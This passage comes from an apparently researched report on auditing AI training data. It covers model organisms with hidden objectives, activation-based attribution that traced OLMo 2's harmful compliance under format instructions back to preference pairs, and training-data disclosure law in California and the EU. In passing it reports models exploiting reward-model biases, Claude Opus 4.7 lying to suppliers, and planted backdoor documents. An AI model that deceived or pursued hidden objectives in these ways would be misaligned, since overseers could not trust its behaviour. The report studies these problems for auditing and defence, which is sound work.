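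Auditors could also find clues outside the training data. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a third-person text about an assistant that behaved strangely, 11.4 per cent of the continuations revealed something about the biases. At that rate, 20 continuations have a 91 per cent chance of including at least one clue, though an auditor would still have to recognise it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a copy of the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B and found that simple questioning revealed almost nothing about the objective. They found a feature in the activations that became active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents. However, the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and they ran no game to test whether auditors would have understood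 it.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Searching the data works when the auditor knows what to search for. Data attribution starts from the behaviour instead and looks for the training examples that caused it. The basic idea is influence, meaning how much the output would change if one example were missing:

influence of an example = P(answer | trained on all the data) − P(answer | trained on all the data except that example)

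If a model gives a harmful answer 8 per cent of the time, and would do so 7.9 per cent of the time without a particular training example, that example's influence is 0.1 percentage points. Measuring this exactly requires a new training run for every example. The measure can also be misleading when many examples teach the same thing, because removing any one changes almost nothing, even though removing them all might change a lot.

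Researchers therefore estimate influence from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text is a list showing how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. One training step on an example moves the weights a small distance η against that example's gradient, so the effect on the answer is about

change in loss on the answer ≈ −η × (gradient for the answer · gradient for the example)

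If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and training on the example makes the answer more likely. Older methods, called influence functions, also correct for how the gradients change during training, but this correction takes a lot of computing. Even the simpler version requires a gradient for every example.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, use activations instead of gradients. Their method is for preference pairs, which are prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer. It runs both answers through the model as it was before training on the pairs, averages the activations over each answer and subtracts:

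example vector = activations for the preferred answer − activations for the rejected answer

This is roughly the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They calculate a second vector for the behaviour, using the model's answers to one prompt before and after training:

behaviour vector = activations for the new answer − activations for the old answer

The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score suggests that the pair taught the behaviour, and a strongly negative score suggests that it taught the opposite. The score is only correlational evidence, so the researchers test it by changing the highest-scoring pairs and training the model again.

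### How OLMo 2 learned a harmful habit

Xiao and Aranguri applied the method to OLMo 2 7B, whose preference data Ai2 had published, and studied a habit the model had acquired by accident. Before training on preference pairs, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests in their tests. Afterwards it still refused them when they were made on their own, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction about form, such as a limit of 50 words. One such request was for a message spreading false information about a competitor.

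The researchers took 120 prompts of this kind from a public collection of real conversations and generated 100 answers to each. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, classified 7.63 per cent of the answers as harmful. A safety test that used harmful requests on their own, without instructions about length or style, would have missed the problem. Such instructions are common. A hospital might, for example, tell its model in every prompt to keep letters under 200 words.

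To build the behaviour vector, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and found 150 on which only the newer model complied, and only with the added instruction. They averaged the vectors for these 150. As a check, they added this average to the older model's activations. The older model's rate of harmful answers rose from zero to as much as 29 per cent on requests with an added instruction, but hardly changed on requests without one.

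They then scored all 378,341 preference pairs. The highest-scoring pairs mostly involved requests for crude, explicit or insulting material, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. In these pairs, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. One preferred answer was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The lowest-scoring pairs favoured refusal, including one in which the rejected answer was a sarcastic review of a children's television programme.

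Nobody had included the top pairs in the data to make the model less safe. Ai2 had collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o score them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a random one of the others became the rejected one. A grader that rewards following instructions closely will probably sometimes score a well-written harmful answer above a refusal.

The researchers removed the highest-scoring pairs, or reversed them so that the refusal became the preferred answer, and repeated the preference training. They compared their method with a gradient method, a language model that looked for pairs whose preferred answer was more toxic than the rejected one, and random selection. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after each change.

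| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Activation vectors | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Language model judging toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that scored highest on activation vectors, about 8 per cent of the data, cut harmful answers by 63 per cent, and reversing them cut harmful answers by 78 per cent. Removing the same number of pairs at random made little difference, which is strong evidence that the high-scoring pairs helped to cause the harmful answers.

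The comparison between the methods is less certain. Removing random pairs gave results between 6.67 and 8.18 per cent, so differences of about a point may be due to chance variation between training runs. Reversing random pairs also lowered the rate by about a third, so some of the 78 per cent didn't depend on finding the right pairs.

Removing pairs had no clear effect on the model's maths or its ability to follow instructions. Reversing 30,000 of them lowered its score on grade-school maths from 72.5 to 68.2 per cent and raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 6.8 to 11.2 per cent. Reversing random pairs did about the same damage, so the cause was probably how many pairs were reversed rather than which ones.

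Although the toxicity judge was given no information about word limits, removing the 3,000 pairs it ranked highest cut harmful answers by more than half. Ai2 could have run this kind of check before training for about $500, without knowing that the habit would appear. Unlike with the Reagan examples, inspecting the data could have found much of the problem, because the pairs that caused it were recognisably bad.

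Scoring the data cost about $30 with activation vectors and $320 with the gradient method. The $30 does not include the cost of finding the 150 requests. To find them, the researchers generated about 3.2 million answers.

Some of the 20 source models, including GPT-4o and versions of InternLM and Gemma, supplied far more than their share of the harmful preferred answers. The researchers used a variant of their method to identify the four worst sources. When they dropped every pair whose preferred answer came from one of these four, the rate fell to 1.17 per cent, lower than after any change to individual pairs. A developer with good records of where its data came from could do this without reading the pairs.

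Finding an unknown habit is harder than tracing a known one. Xiao and Aranguri also compared random prompts with random preference pairs and grouped those with similar scores. One group consisted of harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, and others reflected bold headings and longer replies to greetings. A person still had to decide which groups were worrying. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a plainer account of the work from Goodfire, the company where Aranguri is based, doesn't claim that grouping alone would have identified the effect of the added instructions.

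The study covers one habit in one family of models, partly because few other developers publish the data and intermediate versions such a study needs. A deployer of OLMo 2 could have found the habit without these, by adding its usual instructions to a set of harmful requests. It could then have filtered out harmful answers or trained the model further to refuse, but it couldn't have known which examples were responsible or warned other developers using them. With a closed model, only the developer can trace the cause. Andon Labs could see Claude Opus 4.7 lying to suppliers, but only Anthropic could connect the dishonesty to the business training.

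## Training data disclosure and what it reveals

Developers that keep their training data private can still disclose some information about it, and laws in California and the European Union now require most companies that release language models to do so. How much an organisation using a model, such as a hospital or bank, can learn about the data depends on the kind of disclosure.

### From a summary to the files themselves

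A summary describes the data in general terms, such as "public web pages and licensed text". A list of sources names each collection and website. A searchable index lets anyone check whether a word or sentence occurs in the data, without giving them the files. A full release makes the files public, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. In a confidential inspection, the developer shows the files to chosen outsiders, who publish only their conclusions.

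| | Privacy | Test scores | Harmful content | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Whether the data includes personal information | Whether the developer says it removed test questions | Which filters the developer says it used | Very little |
| List of sources | Which sites might hold a person's details | Whether anyone has found a test in one of the sources | Whether anyone has found illegal or planted material in one of the sources | Which models wrote the synthetic text |
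| Searchable index | Whether a name or address occurs | Whether a question occurs, and how often | Whether known items occur | Whether a suspected cause is present |
| Full release | An estimate of how much personal data there is | Near copies of questions too | An estimate for the whole corpus | What changes when someone retrains without part of the data |

Inspectors can do everything in the last row, but everyone else has to trust their report. An index can also do harm. If a clinic let anyone search the records used to train its HIV model, a neighbour could enter someone's name to find out whether they were in the records.

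### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current wording. The developer of a generative AI system available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets, covering:

1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
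4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
10. when the developer collected the data
11. when it first used the data
12. whether it used synthetic data

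The law applies retroactively to systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains.

Only the seventh topic deals directly with privacy, and a developer can answer it with just "yes". No topic covers test questions or dangerous science, though a developer could mention under the ninth that it had removed them. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, the phrase "high-level summary" replaced a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. The firm asks whether a developer could now list its sources without indicating who supplied which dataset.

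Perkins Coie quotes the bill's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, as wanting consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, however, covers all its systems at once in five short paragraphs. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens" and acknowledges that some of the data may include personal information. A hospital choosing between two OpenAI models could not learn from it how they differ.

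Anthropic's Californian statement goes through the topics one by one, and Mondaq found it more detailed than the other company's. Anthropic wrote, for example, that it collects public pages with a general-purpose crawler and that its data includes personal information only incidentally. But neither company named any datasets.

### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, and providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply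 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

The template's questions are more specific than those in the Californian law. They cover the amount of text, images, audio and video, the latest collection date, and six kinds of source: public datasets, licensed or other private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. They also cover how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

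Providers that run crawlers must summarise the most relevant domain names. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that this means the top 10 per cent, but that the Commission had not made clear whether to count text, images and other content separately or together.

The provider discloses the size of its training data by ticking one of three boxes. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found that xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 were all in the top box, for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. Both corpus sizes in the Hubble experiments would fall into the middle box, although models trained on the smaller corpus memorised noticeably more of the inserted text.

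### What the companies published

The table compares the completed templates with what Ai2 has published about Olmo 3. It draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and, for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Olmo 3 |
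|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | None | None | All |
| Crawled websites named | None | X | None | All, in the files |
| Text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining (7B model) |
| Models named as writing synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Grok 4.3 | The Gemini 3 family | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 and others |
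| Conversations with users | ChatGPT and Codex | Grok | Gemini Apps | Public ChatGPT logs |

OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", instead of the domain names called for in the template. OpenAI and xAI also used other models to write training text but don't name them, and Google says only that it may do so. Some of the models OpenAI used were third-party, so some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour may come from another company's training data, and the same may be true of Olmo 3.

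OpenAI and xAI both write that they use "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information. Neither gives an amount or an error rate. None of the three companies mentions removing test questions, and the template has no question about it. A deployer therefore can't use these documents to decide whether to trust a benchmark score.

The answers on illegal content are a little more informative. OpenAI writes that its measures may include comparing files with fingerprints of known illegal material, the method that found abuse images in LAION-5B. Google writes that its filtering may cover abuse images. xAI lists keyword rules and classifiers but doesn't mention abuse images or fingerprints. A company that deploys an image generator needs to know whether the developer ran such checks, and "may" leaves that unclear.

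The documents contain the least information about learned behaviour. Google describes its post-training data in one sentence, which mentions reinforcement learning data and human preferences. A provider could describe training like Claude Opus 4.7's business training just as briefly, and readers would have no reason to expect dishonesty.

It's also hard to tell whether the answers are right. OpenAI's European summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013, while its Californian statement dates the start of data collection to about 2018. Both could be true if some of the pages predate OpenAI's data collection, but neither document explains the difference.

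The summary for Apertus, a language model from the publicly backed Swiss AI Initiative, is more useful. Maynard reports that the model's developers used public datasets and ran no crawler of their own, so readers can look up the datasets. Ai2 goes further by publishing its training text, which lets readers count copies of a passage and search for test questions.

### Before and after enforcement

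Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Orr reports that the December 2025 edition found the composition of training data among the most opaque subjects, particularly how companies acquire the data and what its characteristics are. The questions are not especially demanding. For the one about acquisition, as given in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, a company has to state which of six methods it uses, such as crawling or licensing, or whether it uses some other method.

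European summaries were also scarce at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, despite an exhaustive search. In their March article about the results, the researchers wrote that four passed and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. Apertus received only A grades. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not yet published any summaries, so the high pass rate mostly reflects who had chosen to publish before anyone could be fined.

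Enforcement quickly increased the number of public training data summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer on the list in August, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since been added.

The quality improved much less. The Lab, an Irish research group, gives one grade for transparency and one for usefulness:

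| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 11 scored B+ or better for usefulness, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta or Microsoft. The Lab focuses particularly on whether copyright holders can act on the information, so a D+ doesn't measure how risky a model is. But its specific complaints matter to deployers too. In August, it found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl hadn't said which version they used. Common Crawl publishes a new version periodically, so without knowing which one a developer used, nobody can look up which pages it had.

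The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't have one. This number is disputable because it includes a Flash-Lite version of Gemini 3.1, which Google treats as covered by its summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI likewise applies its GPT-6 Astra summary to all later releases of that model. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned that providers might present new versions as mere updates to delay their disclosures. Sharing a summary across versions is a problem for deployers because a later version may have had very different post-training.

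In late August 2026, the Commission sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. It is not yet clear whether the Commission will accept the vague summaries that other companies have published.

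### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land. It asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law until the case was decided.

One of xAI's arguments concerns trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't know them. According to Goodwin's (2026) summary of the complaint, xAI argued that publishing the size of its datasets, the types of data it chose and their purpose would destroy the value of its secrets. xAI said the state would then have taken its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It made the same objection to naming any source "beyond the Internet writ large".

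xAI also argued that the law is too vague, and that it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. If the court applied strict scrutiny, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Courts are more lenient about rules for commercial speech, which include many requirements to give buyers facts about a product. In a July 2026 brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta called the disclosures "classic commercial speech".

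Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims about its own data "generalized" and "abstract". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that he also thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He ruled only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and left open whether the law is constitutional.

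xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal so much. A company with a clever secret method for filtering data could state that it filters its data without describing the method.

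At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to publish their summaries. Even a ruling for xAI would only suspend the law while the main case continued.

xAI's European summary, published before the hearing, makes its trade secret argument harder to sustain. In it, the company gave a size range for Grok 4.5's data, described the types of data and named X as a source. For Grok 4.6, an updated version, it added that it had used anonymised records of how people work in Cursor, a programming tool. But it named few other sources, so the summary doesn't show that a full list would be harmless. It also has no bearing on whether California may compel speech.

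*When Courts Become The Regulator* suggests that xAI has to explain why it can't comply when OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Their compliance is weaker evidence against xAI than it seems, because they revealed no secrets largely as a result of naming no datasets. xAI would have a stronger case against having to publish a summary detailed enough to help a deployer.

### Would more detail help?

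Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend the Californian law as the equivalent of an ingredient label. They point out that the public knows about the abuse images in LAION-5B only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. That is a good argument for openness, but not for this law, because a summary of LAION-5B would have described billions of captioned images from the web, whereas Thiel's team needed the links to find the abuse images.

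Orr has a different objection, that even a complete inventory of the data wouldn't explain the decisions behind it. For instance, crawlers can favour older, well-linked English pages from institutions. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make a messy series of decisions look tidy. OLMo 2's harmful behaviour supports his point. An inventory would have listed the preference pairs, but readers also needed to know that GPT-4o had scored the candidate answers to understand why some pairs rewarded harmful ones. Ai2 had published that too, and the case shows why developers should disclose their methods along with their data.

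Orr says copyright lawsuits have encouraged developers to be secretive about their training data. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments, and a list of crawled sites could help the next company that wants to sue. Rights holders would reply that disclosure is meant to help them bring such claims. The UK government hasn't sided with either group. In its August 2026 response to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted works, it said it was still considering what information would be useful and what developers could reasonably provide.

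Blankvoort and colleagues answer complaints about the burden of disclosure by noting that small research teams and open-source developers have written good summaries without being overwhelmed. This shows that the paperwork is manageable, but not that disclosure would do equally little harm to a commercial developer, since a team that uses only public datasets has few secrets to lose and no licensing contracts to protect.

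A hospital could rely on a model's exam score even if the developer kept its training data private, as long as an inspector the hospital trusts could confirm that the developer had removed that exam from the data.

### Checking that a disclosure is true

The developers wrote all these summaries themselves, and Maynard notes that nobody has audited the figures. Outsiders can occasionally catch a false statement. For example, OpenAI says its crawler is designed to respect instructions not to collect a page. A news site that gives this instruction could test the claim by hiding random strings in its pages, though the limits described earlier apply.

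A stronger method is a proof of training data, which lets a verifier check that a particular set of files produced a particular model. Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its files in the order it will use them. Changing even one character in the files would change the fingerprint. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and publishes their fingerprints too.

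The verifier later gets confidential access to the files and the saved weights, and checks them against the fingerprints. It then picks some stretches of training at random, repeats each one from its starting weights with the stated data, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer used undisclosed text in c of the m stretches, and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching it is roughly

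P = 1 − (1 − c/m)^k

Suppose training is divided into 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 20 of them, using about 2 per cent of the computation of the original training. If the developer added pirated books to 100 of the stretches, the verifier has an 88 per cent chance of noticing. If the developer used undisclosed text in only one stretch, the chance is 2 per cent. One thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining is nearly 6 billion tokens, so a single stretch could hold the 250 planted documents from the backdoor experiments many times over.

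The method therefore works best for detecting large omissions. Computers also rarely reproduce a training run exactly, so the verifier has to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide a small change within them. For reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to save the model's own answers and their scores. A successful proof establishes only which files went into the model, so someone still has to read or search them to learn what they contain.

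Regulators can obtain some of what a verifier would need. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand technical documentation and other compliance materials, and that a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers faces a fine. The Office can also ask for any additional information necessary to show compliance, which might include samples of the training data, but the law mainly requires documents about the data.

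Some developers have also begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Neither arrangement necessarily covers training data. An assessor can test a model's behaviour, or check how a company monitors its AI agents, without seeing the data the model was trained on. Before relying on an assessor's report on privacy or contamination, a hospital should find out whether the assessor had access to the training files, which stages of training they covered and what the assessor searched for.
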